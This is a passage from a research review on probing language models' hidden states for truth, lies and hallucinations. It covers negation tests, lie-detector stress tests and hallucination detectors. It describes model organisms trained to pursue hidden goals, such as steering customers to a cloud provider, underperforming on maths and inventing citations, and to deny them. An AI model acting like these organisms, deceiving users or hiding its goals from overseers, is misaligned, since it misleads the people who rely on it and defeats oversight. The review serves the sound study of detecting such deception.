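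The only evidence on multiple negations is behavioural. Hasan and colleagues cite an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions in 77% of cases under simple negation and in all cases under compound negation. Those answers may reflect how the models interpreted the questions, and they don't show what the models' hidden states contain.

### What a successful probe would show about belief

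Levinstein and Herrmann chose negation because formal theories of belief require the probabilities assigned to a statement and its negation to sum to 1. A probe that gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 should give "Paris is not in France" 0.1. An AUROC doesn't test this, because a probe that gave the second statement 0.6 could still rank all true statements above all false ones, even though 0.9 and 0.6 could not both be the model's degrees of belief.

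A belief should also stay the same when irrelevant information changes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tested probes on statements that followed supporting or contradicting sentences, some of them negated. The probes' estimates often changed even when the context should not have affected whether the statement was true.

A probe that survives negation could still be tracking either what the model believes or what is true, because most test statements are simple facts that capable models know. Bao and colleagues suggest that truth probes probably capture an overlap between facts and what people widely accept. Statements that a model consistently gets wrong would help separate these possibilities. If a model has learned that Lyon is the capital of France, a belief probe should classify "Lyon is the capital of France" as true and its negation as false, while a probe for actual truth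 should do the opposite.

A model may also have no information about whether a statement is true. A probe with two classes still has to label the statement true or false, so a low score for "true" could mean either that the model represents the statement as false or that it lacks this information. This resembles the difference between a feature that encodes a dog's absence and a "dog" feature that is inactive. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a probe with more than two classes, partly because they think several assumptions behind existing truth probes are mistaken.

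Finally, beliefs normally influence what someone says and does, and the causal evidence that truth directions influence a model's answers is mixed. In Laubrock's fine-tuned models, moving the hidden state at the answer position along the truth direction for negated statements shifted the answers as predicted, and by more than control directions did. This did not happen in the base versions of the same models. Ying and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.3 70B along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, but steering it along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The direction that generalises best may therefore be one the model hardly uses when it answers.

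## Lie detection as the detection of a mismatch

A truth probe, even one that survives negation, is not yet a lie detector. It estimates whether a model represents a sentence such as "Lyon is the capital of France" as false. The model might do so while reading a user's message, while quoting a common error or while giving the sentence as its own answer, and only the answer could be a lie. To detect lies as such, a probe would have to read a mismatch between what the model believes and what it asserts. The argument that this is possible has six premises:

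1. A lie is a statement that conflicts with what the speaker believes.
2. A model holds something like beliefs.
3. It also represents what it is asserting.
4. It computes the conflict between the two.
5. A probe can read that conflict, and not just something that usually accompanies it.
6. The probe still works in situations unlike those in its training.

### Truth, conflict and intention

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. They note that everyday usage typically also requires an intention to deceive. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, also leave out intention, but they count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, even if it is true. These definitions are easier to apply than ones that require intention, but they exclude misleading truths and may include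 fiction.

A detector could therefore test whether a statement is true, whether it conflicts with the model's belief, or whether it is intended to deceive the user. The table shows how ideal detectors would respond. The fact-checker uses evidence from the world, while the truth probe uses only the model's hidden states.

| Case | Fact-checker | Truth probe | Conflict detector | Intention detector |
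|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie: a sales assistant that knows a phone is faulty tells a customer it works | False | False | Alarm | Alarm |
| Role-played villain: in a story the user requested, the villain swears that the Earth is flat | False | False | Alarm, if it uses the model's ordinary belief | No alarm |
| Honest mistake: a model that doesn't know when a museum opened guesses the wrong year | False | Uncertain | No alarm | No alarm |
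| Sincere falsehood: a model that learned from false articles that Lyon is the capital of France says so | False | True | No alarm | No alarm |
| Misleading truth: the sales assistant mentions only the phone's good reviews | True | True | No alarm | Alarm |

The model itself makes every statement in the table, so the truth probe outputs "false" exactly when the conflict detector finds a conflict. The two differ when a user writes that the Earth is flat. The truth probe should still output "false", but there is no conflict because the model has asserted nothing. A test that uses only a model's own statements therefore cannot distinguish a truth probe from a conflict detector.

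### What does the model believe?

Researchers usually treat a model's answer as evidence of what it believes if the model gives that answer consistently when nothing pushes it towards another. In one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral runs, then used a hint to push it towards a different one.

Role-play seems to leave a model's beliefs mostly in place. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and applied a truth probe to false claims that people of the time accepted. On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1, training the model on in-character dialogues raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended the claims 14% of the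 time. But they scored 0.43 after training, so the probe did not clearly classify these plausible errors as false.

Other training may also change what a model represents as true. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. This training raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in a wider set. A model prompted to act as a villain therefore mostly contradicts what it still represents as true, but a model that became one through harmful training may represent some of its false claims as true.

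The main objection is that a model may have no single set of beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained Qwen3.6 27B to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free users. In enterprise conversations, their probe distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. In conversations with free users, it flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal, no more than its false-alarm rate. They suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no such goal. The probe may instead have missed a lie, and telling these explanations apart would require independent evidence of what the persona believes.

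Cooney and colleagues point out that finding evidence that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only test detectors on lies they can already expose in some other way. They also surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, and found little such evidence. A model trained to claim that the sky is green, for example, might sincerely believe it, or might have learned the answer as a reflex.

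They therefore trained 13 organisms of their own, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One kind treats every user as female, another underperforms on maths questions in English, and a third invents citations. Each organism mentions its secret in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer. Cooney and colleagues discarded runs whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested the gender and maths organisms on unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where word endings reveal the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the gender they were trained on in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on the other. These checks give better evidence of belief than a denial alone, but the researchers had also trained the organisms on written reasoning, which may not reflect the computation behind the answer.

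### From belief to assertion

A model's hidden states carry information about the words it has written, but it is less clear whether they mark those words as the model's own assertion. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found signs that models prepare a lie in advance. They told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about the capital of Australia and applied the logit lens to the formatting markers between the question and the answer. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared there before the model had written anything. Blocking the markers' attention to the subject of the question, or to words such as "lie", disrupted the lie.

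Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads to zero reduced lying to the rate of ordinary wrong answers. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) had earlier reported that intervening on 46 heads made a larger model answer honestly despite instructions to lie. But these heads may only carry out the instruction. A model asked for "an Australian city that is not the capital" could also answer "Sydney", without lying. If the same heads mattered there, their role would be to choose a wrong candidate, not to assert something the model disbelieves.

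There is some evidence that models compare their output with an earlier internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers prefilled a model's response with the unnatural answer "bread", and the model later called it an accident. When they had injected a "bread" vector into its activations before that answer, the model accepted the word as intended. The effect was clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. However, this mismatch is between plan and output, so it would be absent in a model that planned its lie. The comparison may also involve little information about the concept itself. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can notice an injected concept without knowing which one it is, and often guess "apple".

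### A signal that something is wrong

The best causal evidence concerns models that agree with a user's mistake. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the attention heads of twelve models by how much each head's output differed between true and false statements, and again by how much it differed between users' correct and incorrect opinions. In the median model, 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Many of these shared heads were also among the top heads when seven of the models lied on instruction.

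In Gemma 2 2B, silencing the shared heads raised agreement with users' errors from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%). The heads evidently help this model avoid agreeing with false claims. But they respond to a false statement whether it stands alone or comes from a user or the model. This fits a signal that a statement is wrong better than a signal that the model is saying something it doesn't believe.

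Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, claims to have found a signature of the conflict itself. One GPT-2 model learned to answer correctly, except after a trigger, when it gave a wrong answer. A second model learned only the wrong answers, so it had no learned truth to contradict. This is a useful control, because both models give the same wrong answers and only one should have a conflict. Nyoma arranged each layer's hidden states in a matrix, one row per token, and computed

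residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

The singular values measure how much the matrix varies along its main directions, so a higher residual rank means the states are harder to compress. In the smaller GPT-2, the residual rank was 0.165 for lies, 0.077 for the second model's wrong answers and 0.076 for honest answers.

However, the trigger also makes the lying prompt longer, and a longer prompt can raise the measure even without a conflict. If all singular values were equal, 10 tokens would give 1 − 8/10 = 0.20 and 12 tokens would give 1 − 8/12 = 0.33. Nyoma controlled for length in a different model by adding repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts, and lies still scored higher on all 20 facts. But repeated filler adds less variety than the role-play instructions in the lying prompts, so the control doesn't rule out an effect of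 the prompt.

### What earlier probes detect instead

Most deception probes are built from contrasts that involve more than a conflict with belief, such as the contrast between being told to be honest and being told to lie. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Their dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models. For each question, a model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters.

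In this form, the system prompt gives away which answer is false. The researchers therefore also placed both answers under the character's prompt. They built three further tests in which something that usually accompanies truth points the other way:

- Likelihood: earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more likely.
- Persona belief: the prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, such as "7 × 6 = 13".
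- Compliance: the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones. The second row shows the researchers' adaptation of the first row's method to conversations.

| Probe and its training contrast | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
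|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark, Bürger: true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as assistant answers | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Zou: told to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: told to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
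| Cooney: answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Cundy: honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| MacDiarmid: "yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: "yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| von Klinski: facts, plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

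On the compliance test, every earlier probe but one scored below chance, and the exception gave reversed scores on other tests. The Cundy probe, for example, ranked the wrong but compliant answer as more truthful in 97% of comparisons. The researchers' own probe, in the last row, was trained to separate truth from compliance, using some questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on the three special tests are therefore unsurprising, and its 0.98 on the characters is more informative.

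Some detectors might score low because they correctly detect something other than what the test measures. Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's falsehood as a lie because it contradicts the assistant's usual belief, though they acknowledge that such answers are not clear examples of deception. An ideal detector of intent to deceive would not flag an assistant openly role-playing a flat-earther, so it would fail the test. They also kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly, so its beliefs always match the truth. Their new probe may therefore be a good truth probe that is harder to mislead, and the test cannot show that it detects a conflict between what the assistant says and what it believes.

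### When the correct answer and the output coincide

Training on honest examples alone creates a similar ambiguity. In Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, the secret bit and the answer the game requires are the same for allies, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either one. If the model makes no mistakes, the probe could also be detecting the model's actual output.

The near-zero AUROC that Jayabahu found with rivals held for several models. In five training setups across three model families, the model almost always lied to rivals. Probes trained on allies scored between 0.000 and 0.056 for the true bit in these setups, while probes trained on both roles scored 1.000. The meanings of the answer letters changed from trial to trial, so the probes couldn't rely on a fixed letter.

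The ambiguity doesn't always produce a reversed probe. For two models that gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. On one version of the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, two probes scored perfectly with allies but 0.080 and 0.986 with rivals. Testing the probes on additional honest conversations would not have revealed this difference.

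Adding rivals to the training data produces a better probe for the bit, but not a lie detector. A lie detector would have to be trained to predict whether the answer differs from the bit. In a model that plays perfectly, the answer differs exactly when the user is a rival, so a probe could succeed by detecting the word "rival". The prompt also states the bit, so a probe may be reading a copy of the input rather than a belief.

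A good readout also does not identify what causes the lie. Jayabahu steered a Gemma 2 9B model that always lied to rivals along the direction from the mixed training data, but this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on lies requested by a prompt also work on lies that a model has learned. For the prompted lies, they paired trivia questions with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

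The 13 organisms were much harder. The table compares the median results for three of the detectors. The unrelated-questions method follows a statement with 50 irrelevant yes-or-no questions and classifies the probabilities of the answers.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
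| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

An AUROC of 0.75 with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 suggests that some of the signal remains but the threshold no longer fits. The researchers had set each threshold on ordinary conversations. A threshold error can also make a probe look better than it is. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold calculation in the released code for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, its detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from the reported 96% or more to 73.2%.

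The fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. But the researchers had selected the lies by looking for the secret in that same reasoning, which favours this detector.

Fine-tuning appears to have weakened the "Did you lie?" probe. When Cooney and colleagues gave the original models the gender secret only through a prompt, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the other two detectors in the table were near chance.

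Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained better results in October 2026 with seven of the same organisms, a much larger training set of 163,016 conversations, and probes that combine several layers and tokens. They also tested their cloud-provider model. Across the eight organisms, AUROCs were 0.904 to 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms on maths. The last figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. They argue that, without such a reminder, this model may not believe it has the goal. That may be right, but treating a failed detection as missing belief makes it hard to show that the detector is wrong.

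The probes also separated truthful from false answers about Chinese politics with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. For this test, the researchers used only the most truthful and most deceptive answers, which may also have differed in style.

### The detector closest to a mismatch signal

The training data of Hollinsworth and colleagues come closest to varying belief and assertion independently. In most of the conversations, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". "Yes" is honest if the first answer was accurate and a lie if it was not, and the reverse holds for "No". Neither the first answer nor the "Yes" or "No" alone reveals whether the reply is a lie, so the probe needs information about how the two relate.

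The scoring method provides further evidence. Each conversation's score is the difference between the probe's scores for two alternative replies, "Yes" and "No". If the hidden state were just a sum of one part from the earlier conversation and one from the reply, the first part would cancel out, and a linear probe would give the same difference for every conversation. (Converting scores to probabilities before subtracting could preserve a little information about the earlier conversation.) Yet the simplest probes, which average linear classifiers from several layers, had an AUROC of 0.89 with this method when the large model Kimi K3 pursued hidden side tasks. The model must therefore have combined the reply with what came before.

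The model's internal state after a reply may reflect a mismatch between the reply and what the model predicted, rather than between the reply and what it believes. If the conversation makes "Yes" the natural reply, for example, then "No" is surprising, and the state after it may register that surprise. The relative probability the model gave the two replies detected the organisms' lies about as well as the most complex probe did, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. This result is consistent with either kind of mismatch.

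The tests on model organisms also leave out half of the cases, because the model always denies having the goal. The denial is therefore a lie exactly when the model has the goal, so a probe could succeed by detecting only the goal. The same problem arises when every caption in a mismatch test says that there is a dog. Researchers would need to add cases in which a model with the goal admits it and cases in which a model without the goal falsely claims to have it.

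Other results point to a truth signal. Sturgeon and colleagues applied their probe to statements in the user's turn, and their results changed little when they moved the statements to the model's turn, whereas a conflict signal should depend on who is speaking. None of these detectors has passed a test that separates a conflict with belief from both falsehood and surprise.

### Crossing belief with assertion

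To test whether a model represents the mismatch between what it has learned and what it says, researchers could first teach it invented biographies, with half of the people randomly assigned to Oslo as their birthplace and half to Turin. The model would then tell users where each person was born, with both cities appearing equally often in honest and dishonest answers. Instructions, rewards and formatting rules would favour the honest answer in half the cases and the lie in the rest. The model should generate some of the answers and the researchers should fill in the others, with likely and unlikely answers in both groups. A linear probe trained to distinguish lies from honest answers about some people and tested on others could then succeed only if the model had combined the learned city with the stated one.

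This would still not separate conflict from falsehood, so the same sentences must also appear where the model doesn't assert them. If the model has learned that Mira was born in Oslo, the signals should respond as follows:

| Use of "Mira was born in Turin" | Truth signal | Conflict signal |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives it as its answer | False | Active |
| The user writes it | False | Inactive |
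| The model quotes it and calls it wrong | False | Inactive |

To separate what the model believes from what is true, the researchers could add facts that the model has learned wrongly. If it has learned the wrong capital for a country, a conflict signal should stay inactive when it sincerely gives that answer and become active when it gives the right one in an attempt to lie. Testing true statements meant to mislead, and stories written at a user's request, would show whether the signal instead tracks the intention to deceive.

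An intervention would test whether the model uses the signal. If it does, removing the signal after a lie should make the model less likely to report that its answer differed from what it believes, but the model should still be able to say where Mira was born. Adding the signal after an honest answer should make the model say it doesn't believe that answer. Random vectors of the same size should have neither effect.

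## Internal signals as checks for errors and hallucinations

A model can be wrong without lying, for example because it learned the wrong capital for a country or misread a photograph, so a lie probe should miss such errors. A check for errors has to predict whether the answer disagrees with the facts or the image, and the model's hidden states may contain no information about that. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains that late hidden states must reflect whether a model refuses a question or makes up an answer, because the model itself determines this, while the correctness of an answer also depends on the world. In the paper's tests, hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points more accurately than features of the prompt did.

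### Checks that compare answers

Some errors can be detected from a model's answers alone. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for errors in tasks that people cannot grade, either because the model outperforms them or because nobody knows the answer yet. People can still check whether the model's answers are logically consistent. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, GPT-4 forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

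The simplest check is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and this should hold for truth probes too. If a model gives a probability of 0.8 that a museum will open by June and 0.4 that it will not, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would pass, even if the museum had closed for good.

Checks on hidden states can catch some errors that this rule misses, but both kinds of check have a blind spot for false beliefs:

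| Error | Asking the question and its negation | Reading hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| The model guesses, and the guess changes with the wording | Often catches it | Catches it if the states reflect uncertainty |
| The model answers "yes" to everything | Catches it | Catches it if the states separate true from false, and may reveal the right answer |
| The model states a falsehood consistently, but its states favour the truth | Misses it | Catches it |
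| The model has learned something false | Misses it | Misses it, unless such errors share some other feature, such as an obscure topic |

Negation can also cause false alarms. Yoon and colleagues found that models often repeat their answer when the question is negated, so the two answers can conflict even if the model knows the fact. Restricting late attention heads reduces but does not eliminate errors on negation. Inserting "not" can also make a model more likely to agree, so Hasan and colleagues paired "Is it true that" with "Is it false that", which keeps the two forms symmetrical.

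The answer format also affects a model's verdicts. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B judged whether answers were correct. Its verdicts scored 0.479, about chance, when "No" stood for "correct", but 0.754 when "0" did. An inconsistency may therefore come from the format rather than the fact in question.

A successor to these checks, described in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026), uses inconsistency to decide which answers to recheck. It applies to logic questions whose answer is true, false or unknown. The procedure prompts the model with a hypothesis and with the same hypothesis preceded by "NOT:", a label defined in the prompt. If one answer is "true" and the other "false", it accepts both. If either is "unknown", it prompts the model again to look for reasoning that gives a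 decisive answer. The final pair is more likely to be consistent, but it is only as reliable as that decisive answer.

Another output check is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how much its answers vary. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared this with P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, and with a hidden-state probe. Both output measures detected failures better than the probe. But the probe needs only one pass and no answer, while measuring variation took twenty answers per question and P(True) needs an answer and then another pass to score it.

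### Predicting a hallucination before the answer

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) used this advantage to predict hallucinations before a model had written anything. They asked eight vision-language models, of about 2 to 12 billion parameters, 10,000 questions about images. The questions came from six benchmarks and covered subjects such as objects, visual illusions and mathematical diagrams. GPT-4 labelled the hallucinations by comparing the models' answers with the correct ones. It agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200 cases.

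For each model, the researchers trained small neural networks as probes on three kinds of state. The two rows for the language model refer to its final layer.

| State | What it can reflect | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average output of the image encoder | Image | 0.69 |
| Language model, last image position | Image | 0.69 |
| Language model, last position of the question | Image and question | 0.87 |

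A probe at the last position of the question reached an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.93 on seven of the eight models and 0.61 on the eighth, FastVLM 7B. Running the probe takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, so a system could use it to refuse risky questions or pass them to a stronger model.

The first row suggests that the signal partly reflects how difficult the task is. The image encoder never receives the question, so its output cannot show whether the question fits the image. A probe on that output still reached 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, presumably because the model makes more errors on some kinds of image than on others. Hallucination rates ranged from about 6% in one subject area to 47% in another.

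Such differences alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of questions about videos and 5% of questions about photographs, and a test has 100 of each. A detector that flags every video question catches 40 of the 45 errors, or 89%, and leaves 95 of the 155 correct answers unflagged, or 61%. Its AUROC is (0.89 + 0.61)/2 = 0.75, although it does not distinguish right answers about videos from wrong ones.

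Results within single areas are therefore more informative. On attribute recognition, the probes at the end of the question had an average AUROC of 0.86, so they detected more than which area a question came from. On questions about time and video, where the models hallucinated most, the average was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The probes predicted errors about objects (0.88) better than errors about relations between objects (0.71), which image-text matching models also handle poorly. The main results compare the probes only with one another, so they don't show whether the model's confidence in its answer would have predicted errors just as well.

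*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tests some simpler explanations, though on questions without images. Before the model answered, linear probes separated questions it could answer from those it could not, with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. Predictions based on question length reached at most 0.58, and those based on the popularity of the subject at most 0.60. However, the model had failed every question in the second group in all eight attempts, and questions it sometimes gets right would be harder to classify.

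### A detector that only counts words

A detector that runs while the model writes can check each object as the model mentions it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven such detectors on captions for 5,000 COCO photographs. Two use only the model's output probabilities for the word. The other five use internal signals:

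- Internal Confidence applies the logit lens to the image positions and checks how strongly they predict the object.
- Contextual Lens compares the word's hidden state with those of the image patches.
- GLSim makes a similar comparison and also compares the word with the end of the prompt.
- SVAR adds up the attention from the word to the image.
- PAS adds up the attention from the word to the earlier words of the caption.

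Chen and colleagues compared these methods with a detector that uses only a word's position in the caption, and rates an object as more likely to be a hallucination the later it appears. Averaged over six models, the position detector had an AUROC of 0.797, while the best internal method, SVAR, had 0.813. Dividing the position by the length of the caption raised the position detector's AUROC to 0.805.

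| Model | Better output measure | Position alone | Best internal method for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.736 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.734 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 0.825 | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.685 | 0.739 | 0.793 |
| InternVL2 8B | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.673 | 0.722 | 0.802 |

In the three older models at the top, position does nearly as well as the best internal method. In the three newer models, the best internal method leads by 0.04 to 0.08, so the close averages understate its advantage there.

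Position predicts hallucinations because they tend to come late in a caption. Models usually describe large, obvious objects first and small ones later, and they may infer later objects from what they have already written. A detector could therefore match the position baseline without using position, if it responded to the same hard objects that tend to come late.

Chen and colleagues tested which methods depend on an object's position in the text by deleting all the sentences before it and measuring how far each method's score for the object fell. Deletion also removes the meaning of those sentences, so in a second version they replaced the sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removes the meaning without moving the object much closer to the start. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, position accounted for about 20% of the fall in Contextual Lens's scores, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for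 PAS. Internal Confidence's scores did not change, because it uses only the image positions.

The two attention-based methods may depend on position because attention weights add up to 1. As a caption grows, its earlier words can take weight away from the image, regardless of what the image shows.

In a further test, the researchers kept each caption and its labels but replaced the photograph with a grey image. A detector that checks words against the image should then perform at chance, because none of the objects are visible. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, Internal Confidence and both output measures fell to chance or below, and Contextual Lens and GLSim fell to just above it. The performance of SVAR and PAS hardly changed, so their ability to separate hallucinated objects from real ones had depended little on the photograph.

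The grey image also divided the hallucinations into two groups. If the model still predicted the hallucinated word without the photograph, the error probably came from language. The internal methods clearly outperformed the output measures on these errors, but not on errors that depended on the photograph. Their advantage is therefore smallest on the errors for which comparing the caption with the image would matter most.

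Finally, Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest or least obvious things first, which made hallucinations appear much earlier in the captions. For LLaVA-1.5 13B, an object's position then predicted hallucinations no better than the output measures did, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance, behind the other three internal methods. A change of objects cannot explain the drop, because the comparison used objects that appeared in both kinds of caption. The prompt's effect was stronger in some models than in others.

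In some models, SVAR and PAS mostly measure how much text came before the word rather than whether the caption and image agree. Similarly, the probe for missing parts of objects may have detected traces of image editing rather than the missing parts.

### What hidden states add to the output

A probe can have a high AUROC even when the same errors could be detected without looking inside the model. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much a strong detector improved when they added the score of a hidden-state probe. Without the probe, the detector used the prompt, the wording and format of the answer, the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence where available, and the answer's agreement with other sampled answers.

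The tests consisted of two tasks with questions about computer security. In the open task, a model had to give the catalogue number of a weakness or attack technique, and a number missing from the catalogue counted as an error. The other task was multiple choice.

| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, open | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
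| Llama 3.1 8B, open | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The probe was more accurate on the open task but added less there because the baseline was already close to perfect. A better method for reading Qwen's hidden states raised the probe's AUROC on that task from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from adding the probe rose only to 0.004.

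The open task may understate what hidden states can add. The same invented catalogue number could appear in both the training and the test data, so the baseline could memorise it. For Qwen, the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Hidden states might add more for numbers absent from the training data, but Li, Ma and Wang say they cannot tell from their data.

Weak baselines make the gain from internal signals look larger. Llama's gain on multiple choice was 0.060 when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, but 0.039 when it also included Llama's written explanation.

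### A verdict lost at the threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 0.6B in 1,200 trials whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. In half of the trials, one change of meaning had made the conclusion invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its answers did not distinguish valid from invalid conclusions. Yet a linear probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.96, even for argument structures it had not been trained on.

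Most of this knowledge was available without a probe, in the model's output scores. For example, if the logit for "YES" exceeds the one for "NO" by 6 on a valid conclusion and by 4 on an invalid one, the model answers "YES" to both, but moving the threshold from 0 to 5 separates them. In the experiment, the difference between the two logits alone had an AUROC of 0.89, and fitting one threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In versions of the model with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to about 0.01. The models that shifted their scores after "not" but kept the same answer had a similar gap between score and answer.

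The probe had a larger advantage over the logits on a task that involved following moves on a grid, where wrong answers looked no different from right ones. On short paths, which the small model could partly track, the probe scored 0.70 and the logits 0.59. On longer paths, both were near chance.

When the models wrote their own conclusions, the visible text predicted errors better than the hidden states did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, gave an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader could recognise without a probe.

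### Reasoning and actions

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. A probe used the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic problems, before any answer appeared, to predict whether the model would succeed. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities.

Question difficulty could explain much of this lead. On a second set of questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as hidden states did. Kirin therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same question, and the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Difficulty cannot explain this result, which comes from only 73 pairs. A separate language model that read the same tokens did about as well as the probe, so the text itself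 contained much of the information. When several finished answers were available, considering the probe as well as their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about when to abstain.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, detected wrong answers to hard mathematics problems slightly better from a model's hidden states than from its written reasoning. Their hidden-state probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 in both models tested, while a classifier using features of the written reasoning reached 0.77 and 0.78. They also tried to locate the step after which the model could hardly recover, but no single probe did this more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning.

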